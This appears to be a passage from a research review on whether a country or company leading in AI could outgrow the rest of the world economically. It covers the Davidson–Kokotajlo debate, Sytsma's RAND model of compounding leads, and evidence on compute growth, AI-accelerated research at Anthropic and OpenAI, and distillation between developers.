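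Davidson concluded that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thought this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their existing chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the United States might also do it, using obedient AI to block trades. He was unsure whether copying would keep the leader below 90% of world output, because he didn't know how strong the effect of copying would be or how hard governments would try to stop it.

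China might find coordination easier. In the January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

### Kokotajlo's case for a small country

Kokotajlo thought a leader would need much less effort to prevent copying. In the comments on the Forethought article, he repeated his 2019 argument that people would leak, spy and take products apart at human speed, however fast the leader advanced. He added that leaks would become rarer once AI replaced human researchers, because no people would then hold the most sensitive knowledge and a human spy couldn't join a team of AIs in a data center. He also expected a leader with better AI to be much harder to hack.

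He concluded that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo on it.

Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he thought most copying came from sales and public announcements. He also saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than imitation, since an imitator starts with extra clues.

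Kokotajlo had pictured lagging countries relying on human engineers to understand the products of superintelligent AI, whereas Davidson assumed that the United States would be six months ahead of China and that Europe could use AI from both. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if every country had comparable AI. But he thought that systems six months behind would be uncompetitive, and that a copied product would probably be obsolete by the time it was ready. Davidson estimated that six months could mean a millionfold difference in effective compute if progress was as fast as in *AI 2027*. He conceded that Germany might then be unable to catch up using Chinese AI.

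Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about what would happen once software progress levelled off and followers got AI nearly as good as the leader's. Davidson thought the followers could catch up if building robots and factories took many more years. Kokotajlo expected the industrial expansion to overlap with the software explosion, so that by then the leader would already control more than half of the capital that mattered for further growth.

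His example shows that a small country would need much more than a head start. He first supposed that Israel was six months ahead with 5% of the world's compute, but withdrew the example because the United States had more than ten times as much and would catch up quickly. He replaced it with a case in which Israel has superintelligence and the United States needs six more months to build it, which he admitted was unlikely.

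The leading country would also have to deal with companies such as ASML. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and work with the second-placed country instead. Kokotajlo suggested that the leading country could hack ASML, buy it or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson answered that ASML keeps important knowledge offline and in people's heads, and that starting again with its suppliers would take many months.

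Kokotajlo also expected the leader to sabotage its rivals during those six months. Davidson thought the possibility of such a lasting monopoly was Kokotajlo's best argument, because ASML would then have nobody else to wait for. But a country that sabotages its rivals is no longer relying on economic growth alone, and the rivals might respond with force.

### One company against the world

Davidson thought it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might get by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the available compute. A company is better coordinated than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that helped its competitors.

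The company's main problem would be physical capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it, roughly four times yearly world output. In Davidson's example, the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up in AI. If its robots and factories double their own number every month, it ends up with $512 trillion. The result depends heavily on the doubling time.

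| Starting capital | Time available | Doubling time | Final capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 1 month | $512 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 2 months | $23 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 1 year | $1.7 trillion |
| $250 billion | 6 months | 1 month | $16 trillion |

Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which is close to Binder's estimate and far too slow. He explained in the comments on his article that the company couldn't simply continue after its monopoly ended, because competitors with equally good AI and more capital would build more machines, learn more from building them, and improve their designs faster.

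Davidson later decided that the nine months should start when the software explosion ends, not when AGI arrives, because the company would then have better AI and more experience with robots. This made the scenario more plausible. But he also came to think $1 trillion and nine months were too generous, and suggested about $250 billion and six months. With monthly doubling, the company would reach only 4% of the rest of the world's capital. To match the rest of the world, its capital would have to double about every 17 days on average. Davidson expected doubling times to shorten as the technology improved, but he still thought the company would probably fall short.

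Kokotajlo thought a company could succeed by trading. It could sell drugs, films and software, then spend the cash on raw materials and labour to build robots that build more robots. This would get around ESRogs's limit. Both sides might gain equally in dollars, but the company would invest its gains in rapid growth while its customers consumed theirs. Davidson replied that other companies could also spend their money on AI and advanced machines. Kokotajlo answered that the company would keep the best AI and machines for itself.

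### Making a temporary lead permanent

Even a leader that outgrew the world might not stay ahead, because the others would eventually catch up if technology has an ultimate limit. Davidson argues that a leader could prevent this by claiming unowned resources while it is ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could produce vastly more than everyone who stayed on Earth.

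Suppose a technological lead raises the United States from 25% of world output to 90%, and it claims 90% of the solar system's energy. When other countries match its technology, they still have only 10% of the energy. Without those claims, the American share of output might return to about 25% once the others caught up.

It is less clear that a country could become dominant this way. If it had 60% of world output, its rivals might insist on 40% of the new resources, especially if they expected to lose their independence otherwise. Its share would then stay at 60%. The country could take a larger share if the first claimants had a large advantage, or if it could convince the others that it would respect their sovereignty. Davidson left open whether either condition would hold.

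Timing also matters, because a country could lock in a 90% share only if it could use those resources before the others caught up. If its lead peaked a few years too early, it would have much less to lock in.

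## Deployment and reinvestment in the RAND model of two blocs

A lead can also last because it reinforces itself. A country with better AI may use it more widely, learn from that use, earn more and spend the extra income on chips. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) modelled when these effects outweigh copying and the other forces that help a follower catch up. He calls the result a decisive economic advantage. The gap then keeps widening, and without a large outside shock, the follower can't restore the balance by changing its own policies. The term covers only economic resources, not whether the leader could use them to coerce anyone.

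### The gaps and the equations

Sytsma compares two blocs, a leader and a follower, and measures each gap between them as the natural logarithm of the leader-to-follower ratio. A gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

- Δx is the gap in technology, meaning how productive each unit of human or AI labour is.
- Δz is the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI adds to the workforce per person.
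- Δh is the gap in hardware for running AI.
- Δκ is the gap in all other capital per person.

Together they determine the gap in income per person:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. The leader starts with a temporary advantage in technology, deployment and hardware. Once it has faded, the gaps change as follows:

d(Δx)/dt = λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

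d(Δz)/dt = ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

d(Δh)/dt = μΔy + λhΔh

Each of the three λ terms is the rate at which one gap grows or shrinks by itself. If λx is −0.14, copying and other forms of catch-up halve the technology gap in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI speeds up AI research enough that the technology gap grows faster as it widens, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

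The other terms connect the gaps. Better technology leads to wider deployment (ρ), and deployment produces experience that improves the technology (β). Higher income pays for hardware (μ), which allows more deployment. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, τ reduces deployment, and the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

When every other term is zero, the technology ratio stays constant if λx is 0 and grows double-exponentially if λx is positive, as under Ord's x·log x law.

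### When a lead grows

Sytsma considers four cases, depending on whether hardware limits deployment and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| Hardware | Capital | A lead grows if |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Fast | βρ > λxλz, or λx + λz > 0 |
| Plentiful | Slow | The same conditions hold |
| Scarce | Fast | βμ > λx(λh + μ), or λx + λh + μ > 0 |
| Scarce | Slow | βμ > λx(λh + μ), or the system fails one of several longer tests |

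When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if βρ exceeds λxλz. βρ measures how strongly deployment and technology reinforce each other, and λxλz measures how quickly their gaps fade. If both gaps fade by 20% a year, λxλz is only 0.04, so the lead grows if β and ρ are both above 0.2. When hardware is scarce, ρ drops out because better AI alone doesn't let the leader deploy more of it. The leader first has to earn the money for more hardware.

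Slow capital adjustment mainly delays the effect of a productivity gap on income. When capital adjusts quickly, the capital gap immediately matches the productivity gap, so Δy equals Δx + Δz. When capital adjusts slowly, 70% of the productivity gap shows up in income at once. If capital depreciates by 10% a year, half of the remaining 30% takes about ten years to appear.

### A lead that fades and a lead that grows

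Sytsma illustrates the model with several sets of parameters. In the "scaling wall", gaps fade quickly and the links between them are weak. In the "development flywheel", gaps fade almost as quickly, but the links are very strong. In both, the leader gains an extra 0.5 a year in technology, deployment and hardware for six months.

If that advantage then stopped at once, each gap would be about 0.25, and the leader's income per person would be 1.65 times the follower's. Hardware becomes scarce immediately in both examples, because the deployment gap outgrows the hardware gap. With fast capital, the equations give these results:

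| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
| β and ρ | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| τ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| μ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| βμ | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| λx(λh + μ) | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Income ratio after 5 years | 1.19 | 4.1 |
| After 10 years | 1.06 | 22 |
| After 20 years | 1.01 | 1.8 million |

With the flywheel, the ratio of the leader's income to the other bloc's passes 100 after about 12.6 years, even though the technology gap would fade on its own. Learning from deployment isn't enough to cause this without sufficient investment in hardware. If μ were below 0.036 instead of 0.1, the leader would invest too little in hardware and its lead would disappear.

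A third example, the "stable gap", has weaker links, and its gaps fade by themselves at 15% a year. Under the scarce-hardware equations, the lead shrinks with a half-life of about 32 years, although Sytsma presents it as one that persists without exploding. Raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065 would make the lead grow.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges, with every value in a range equally likely.

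| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| λx, technology gap's own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz, deployment gap's own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh, hardware gap's own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β, learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ, effect of technology on deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ, strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ, effect of income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| Capital depreciation | 7% to 12% a year |
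| Each initial advantage | 0 to 1 a year |

He based the range for λz on the spread of smartphones, which went from 10% to 50% of people in four years, and the range for λh on the time needed to build chip factories and data centers. He had no precedent for β or ρ, so their ranges run from no effect to a dominant one.

The simulations cover 20 years, with initial advantages lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The reported counts imply 4,000 runs, 500 for each combination of duration and capital regime. A run counts as "DEA-100" if the leader's income per person reaches 100 times the follower's within the 20 years. Starting from parity, that takes a growth advantage of about 26 percentage points a year. A leader that rich could spend ten times the follower's entire income on hardware using only a tenth of its own.

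| Initial advantage | Fast capital: lead fades | Grows, below 100-fold | DEA-100 | Slow capital: lead fades | Grows, below 100-fold | DEA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% | 20% | 21% | 58% |

Overall, the lead faded in 21% of runs, grew but stayed below 100-fold in 28%, and reached 100-fold in 51%. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often leads faded. This follows from the equations, in which the starting gap affects how large a lead gets but not whether it eventually grows or shrinks.

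A growing lead can still be small. In the runs that diverged but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage because, within the ranges he uses, a positive λx always satisfies one of the conditions for divergence. He also concludes that it isn't necessary, since learning and reinvestment can make a lead grow even when λx is negative, as in the flywheel example.

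In the simulations, extreme gaps were much rarer without an explosion. Of the 2,024 DEA-100 runs, 1,942 had a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the other 82. The loop between deployment and technology drove only two, because growing deployment usually runs into a hardware limit. Runs with a positive λx took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap, and the others generally took longer.

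The 96% share for explosions partly reflects the range Sytsma chose. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5% of runs. About 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. If λx had been positive in only 20% of runs, the overall DEA-100 share would have been about 20% instead of 51%.

The upper limit of 0.5 comes from a case in which only the leader automates AI research. Using Eth and Davidson's work, Sytsma assumes that software efficiency doubles every six months, a growth exponent of 1.4 a year, and that automation quadruples this rate, adding 4.2 a year. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader instead of spreading, which leaves about 0.53. If both blocs automated at the same time, the extra speed would cancel out and this calculation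 would give zero.

The calculation also produces a difference between two growth exponents, which is not the same quantity as λx. A constant difference of 0.5 multiplies the technology ratio by 1.65 every year, whereas a λx of 0.5 multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by 1.65 every year. If the leader's technology starts out 28% better, the constant difference makes it about 190 times as good after ten years, while a λx of 0.5 makes it about 10^16 times as good, even without help from deployment.

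λx can be positive when both blocs automate if they share a growth law that accelerates. For laws of the form k·x^r, λx is roughly r − 1 times the current growth exponent. Davidson and Houlden's median estimates imply an r of about 1.05. With a software growth exponent of 5.6 a year, four times Sytsma's baseline, λx would be about 0.28 before any allowance for copying. An r of 0.95 would give −0.28. Sytsma's range is therefore not absurd, but the sign of λx depends on whether r is above or below 1, and nobody has measured r precisely enough to tell.

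*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) measured catch-up between AI developers. This catch-up gives some reason to expect a negative value, especially since it was largest for weaker models.

The range for μ may be wrong in the other direction. Sytsma based it on spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on AI infrastructure, but μ multiplies the logarithm of an income ratio, so it isn't a share of GDP. In his equation for ordinary capital, the capital gap moves towards the income gap at the rate of depreciation. If hardware behaved the same way and lost 20% of its value a year, μ would be 0.2 and λh would be −0.2. They would cancel in λx(λh + μ), so any learning from deployment would make the lead grow. Followers could prevent this only if they also had a way to catch up in hardware, such as buying from the leader's suppliers.

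### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma then asked what would happen if the follower intervened once the leader's income reached five times the follower's. He tested two groups of policies on the runs that had ended in DEA-100.

"Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and slows its hardware construction. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. It cuts β by 10% and ρ by 20%, and lowers λz by 0.02. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

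| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 67% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial failed, it delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one. The results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs.

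Denial does badly against an explosion partly because Sytsma gave the policy a small effect relative to the values λx can take. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04, while positive values of λx go up to 0.5, so medium denial could make λx negative in only about 8% of explosion runs.

His results only partly support his conclusion that the timing of an intervention matters more than its strength. If there is an explosion, strong denial prevents a 100-fold gap in about 25% of cases when it starts early, compared with 12% when it starts at a fivefold gap. Moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap makes less difference, raising that share from 3% to 12%. Without an explosion, strength matters more. Strong denial works about equally well across the early starting points he tested, but moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap raises the share from 30% to 93%.

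The equations also give little support to the idea that a policy must start by a certain time to work, because its start date doesn't affect whether it eventually shrinks the gap. Delay matters in the simulations because it lets the gap grow closer to 100-fold and because the runs end after 20 years.

It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person could impose full-stack denial. The follower would need to control something the leader can't easily replace, such as ASML's machines.

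### How much deployment teaches

The loops without an explosion depend on β, for which Sytsma had no data. Cursor's *real time rl for composer* describes a small working example of such a loop. Cursor sells an AI coding tool and trains its Composer model on users' reactions, which usually arrive within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as AI agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result.

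*Echo* (2026) argues for a large β. Wide use exposes a model to unusual professional tasks that don't appear on the internet, and better performance on them attracts more users. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a weaker effect, in which experience makes a model cheaper to adapt to particular uses but doesn't improve the underlying model. Deployment would then help a leader keep its customers, but β would be close to zero.

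Deployment can also slow research down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), developers divide their compute among serving customers, improving capability, and researching safety, so serving customers leaves less for the other two. Sytsma leaves out this trade-off and any direct effect of hardware on research. The first omission probably overstates how much deployment helps the leader, and the second understates how much hardware helps.

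He also keeps β constant, so each further increase in the deployment gap adds as much learning as the last. In *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, Tong and Manea (2026) model companies whose machines improve as they collect data, but only up to a limit. Near that limit, a leader would gain little from more data while a follower was still improving quickly.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, find a condition similar to Sytsma's for competing AI companies. Better models attract more users, whose data improves the models, and a small lead grows if this loop is stronger than an opposing force that narrows the gap between companies. They say the outcome depends on the ratio of how efficiently companies extract data from use to how fast that data becomes outdated. But this ratio cancels out of their condition in a steady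 state, because data then arrives exactly as fast as it becomes outdated. With their own values for four equal companies, the loop's strength is about 1.6 and the opposing force is 0.6, so a small lead should grow in their baseline, which they describe as stable.

Sytsma gives the same bloc the initial lead in technology, deployment and hardware, but in reality one bloc may lead in technology and the other in deployment. Tong and Manea note that the United States leads in AI software, while China had installed more than half of the world's industrial robots by 2024. With the flywheel's parameters and plentiful hardware, the bloc with the larger sum of Δx and Δz eventually wins. A bloc with technology twice as good but a third of the deployment would lose, because ln 2 − ln 3 (0.69 − 1.10) is negative.

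### The model's main assumptions

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, so a shortage of workers never limits production. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible. Extra AI adds less to output while people still do much of the work, but this effect disappears as AI takes over their tasks.

That result holds only if AI and people are fairly good substitutes. Suppose instead that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.5. In the appendix's formula, when AI's contribution equals that of human workers, a 1% increase in AI raises effective labour by 0.5%. When AI's contribution is 99 times as large, the same increase raises it by only 0.01%. A leader with far more AI would then gain almost nothing from its extra deployment, and the loops that run through deployment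 would weaken as its lead grew.

The choice of linear equations matters most when gaps are large. If λx is −0.15 because of copying, a 100-fold technology gap adds 0.69 a year to the follower's relative growth. Nelson and Phelps's model, set to the same strength near parity, would add about 15, and the logistic version would add only 0.15. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up became stronger as the gap widened, some gaps that otherwise grow forever would level off, though at a very large size. The flywheel's 1.8-million-fold income gap is therefore better read as showing the direction of change than as a possible outcome.

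Sytsma measures income per person, so a 100-fold gap doesn't mean a 100-fold difference in total resources. If the follower had four times as many people, the leader's total output would be only 25 times as large. The model also has only two blocs, so it can't show followers pooling their markets or a third country supplying both sides. Davidson's calculations suggest that such alliances could determine whether a leader outgrows the rest.

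The equations leave out trade in goods and include technology transfer only as constant rates of catch-up. Those rates stay the same whether the leader sells its AI to everyone or keeps it secret, although Davidson expects most copying to come from sales and public announcements. Sales abroad also split the benefits of deployment. If an American company's AI runs German factories, as in Davidson's example, the company may get the data while Germany gets much of the output. Sytsma's equations use a single deployment gap for both data and output, so the model can't show whether such a sale would strengthen the leader or help the follower catch up.

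## Why developers' rates differ in practice

Sytsma had to guess most of his model's parameters. There is now some evidence about the quantities they represent, such as how fast each developer's compute is growing, how much AI speeds up its research and how much it gains from copying. Much of this evidence comes from the developers themselves, who don't all measure the same things.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

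In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers this far behind can compensate by using their compute more efficiently. They could invent better methods, replicate other developers' methods, or train on the outputs of stronger models. Greater efficiency narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more, because doubling the productivity of everyone's compute leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

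Epoch AI thinks larger developers probably have an advantage in inventing new methods. Testing whether an idea works in large models takes a lot of compute, and AI developers spend most of their compute on experiments. Some ideas also save more compute at larger scale, including the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Larger developers can also pay more, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for differences in prices. On the other hand, a shortage of compute encourages smaller developers to find methods that save it, and DeepSeek has found several. They also lose less when a risky idea fails, because their training runs are smaller.

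Other groups sometimes replicate a developer's advance quickly. After OpenAI announced o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to build one. Outside language models, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team's version scored 80% on a standard test, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

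A follower that learned all of a rival's methods the day the rival released its model would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't replaced their own research. Large developers learn from others too, by reading the academic literature and studying open models. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, and others move in the opposite direction.

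Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that.

Developers with less compute can still improve at the same rate. If two developers' compute quadruples every year and one has a tenth as much as the other, the smaller one reaches the larger one's present level in about 1.7 years, and that delay stays the same. The smaller developer falls further behind only if its compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either.

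### Whose compute is growing faster

Anthropic's spending on compute has risen from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Its spending is growing faster than OpenAI's, but both companies can raise very large sums. Chinese developers have much less income to spend. Epoch AI found that the six leading ones together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

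China's total compute is still growing quickly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that it will rise from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100 chips to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That is a 1.9-fold increase in about a year. If the world's compute continues at its recent rate and grows 2.6-fold in the same period, China's share will fall by about a quarter.

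More than 40% of the Chinese increase would come from renting chips abroad through cloud services, and about 65% of the 2027 total would be US-designed chips. China's growth rate therefore depends heavily on what the American government allows.

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how much China can build with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this is only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat the site could remove and therefore how much power it could use, and then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. The sizes of the substation and the backup generators gave roughly similar figures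 for power.

Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow by about 74% by early 2028, which is slow compared with the largest sites. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the record capacity for an AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, Horinger will have about 3% of the record holder's capacity in early 2028. However, Xataka reports that Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow, though not to close this decade. Another Huawei campus, in Wuhu, is meant to reach the equivalent of 151,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

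Comparing single sites exaggerates the difference between the countries. Horinger has less than 2% of China's estimated total compute, and developers can use many smaller sites or rent chips abroad. The size of one site matters most for the largest training runs.

Xataka attributes the gap to a shortage of good chips, since China has plenty of electricity. Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese site with the same power supply would have only 40% of the compute. Huawei also can't get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per unit of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two suggests the gap in output will only about halve, from roughly 200-fold to 100-fold.

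China could catch up much faster by buying chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exports of three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Since January, the US government has been willing to consider applications to sell these chips to China, subject to conditions.

The record for the largest site among American companies has passed from one company to another several times, and sites built for Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have all held it. More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that only five companies have been able to spend enough to build frontier models, and that three of them have achieved little with the money. It blames Meta's failure on internal dysfunction and frequent changes of leadership.

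### How much AI speeds up research

If AI speeds up all developers' research equally, their relative positions may hardly change. The best evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose headline figures look similar.

| Figure | What it measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic | Speed at which models improve, relative to March 2024–October 2025 | 1 | About 2 in October 2026 |
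| Anthropic on its own research | Share of research and development work that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August |
| OpenAI on its own research | Share of 2–4 hour tasks that agents finish alone | 23% in March 2026 | 46% in October |
| OpenAI on its own research | The same for 4–8 hour tasks | 13% in March 2026 | 35% in October |

Only the first row measures progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for about 11 weeks. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR's overall estimate is that progress is about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages quoted by the blogger TheZvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR is confident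 that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also warned that its index uses easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate real progress, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't judge these points well because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

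The 26% figure describes who does the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used internal messages and documents to rate its research on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, Claude and people collaborate. More than 90% of the work is now at one of these two levels, and Claude does none of it entirely on its own. A task can move up the scale without getting much faster, for example if people have to spend a long time checking the result.

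According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents finish 79% of tasks without help when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. An average across these tasks depends on which ones researchers hand over. It understates progress if researchers give agents harder tasks as the models improve, and overstates it if researchers learn which tasks agents do well and assign more of those.

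Measures of activity are even harder to convert into a speed of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues from this that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's speed of progress.

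In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy expert and author Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that standard tests exaggerate what AI can do. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than popular forecasts predict. This is some reason to expect smaller gains in research than in test scores, although it doesn't show that progress is slowing.

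### A shared acceleration or Anthropic's alone

OpenAI also seems to have sped up, but perhaps by less. According to the Russian outlet iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI estimates that frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is 17% more than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. If Anthropic had also been improving by 14 points a year, a 1.9-fold increase would bring it to about 27 points a year.

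This comparison is too rough to show that Anthropic is pulling ahead. Each company uses its own version of the index, and the two versions may not contain the same tests. The OpenAI and Epoch AI estimates also cover overlapping periods, which would hide some of any recent acceleration. METR's estimate includes several unreleased models, and Anthropic had earlier estimated only a 1.7-fold increase without the newest of them.

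Another measure suggests a sharper change at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for how well its models predict text after pretraining. TheZvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, but a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. The measure also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including most of the progress on reasoning.

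OpenAI explains its acceleration differently from how METR explains Anthropic's. The company mainly credits long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly credits automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Its researchers say that people came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

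The evidence therefore suggests that both companies are improving faster and using AI for much more of their research, but it doesn't show that they have sped up equally. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, and neither company's figures cover Google or the Chinese developers. If those developers have sped up less, the leaders' growth rates have moved closer to each other and further from everyone else's.

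### Distillation

A follower can gain from a rival's faster research by training on the outputs of the resulting model, a practice called distillation. Strictly, the term means training a small model on the probabilities that a larger model assigns to every possible next word. Developers now also use it for training on the larger model's finished answers, which any customer can collect.

Companies routinely distil their own models. OpenAI, for example, distils its "mini" models from its larger ones. American developers object when a competitor distils their models without permission. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with its models. OpenAI and Google have also reported such activity by Chinese companies.

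China's embassy said claims that Moonshot had used restricted American chips and distillation attacks were entirely unfounded, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). Epoch AI has also heard gossip about the reverse, that Anthropic may have trained its models on data from DeepSeek's models.

Developers can probably collect enough data from a rival's model to improve their own. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, from at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion to distil its R1 model into smaller ones. The best of these scored 73% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with R1's 80%. The smallest scored 29%, so there is a limit to how much capability a small model can gain from distillation.

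Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer approach a frontier model's general abilities with several times less compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should put American models 13 months ahead, and that distillation eliminates about half of this lead.

These estimates agree fairly well. If 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months, four times as much is worth 6.5 months, so distillation has the same effect as quadrupling the follower's compute. However, part of the difference may come from published research, staff who change companies and chips missing from the official figures, all of which would help Chinese developers stay closer than their compute suggests.

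Anthropic wants to stop distillation attacks and close loopholes in export controls, which it argues could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit from both policies, but the lower end of its range is close to the Institute for Progress's figure of 13 months.

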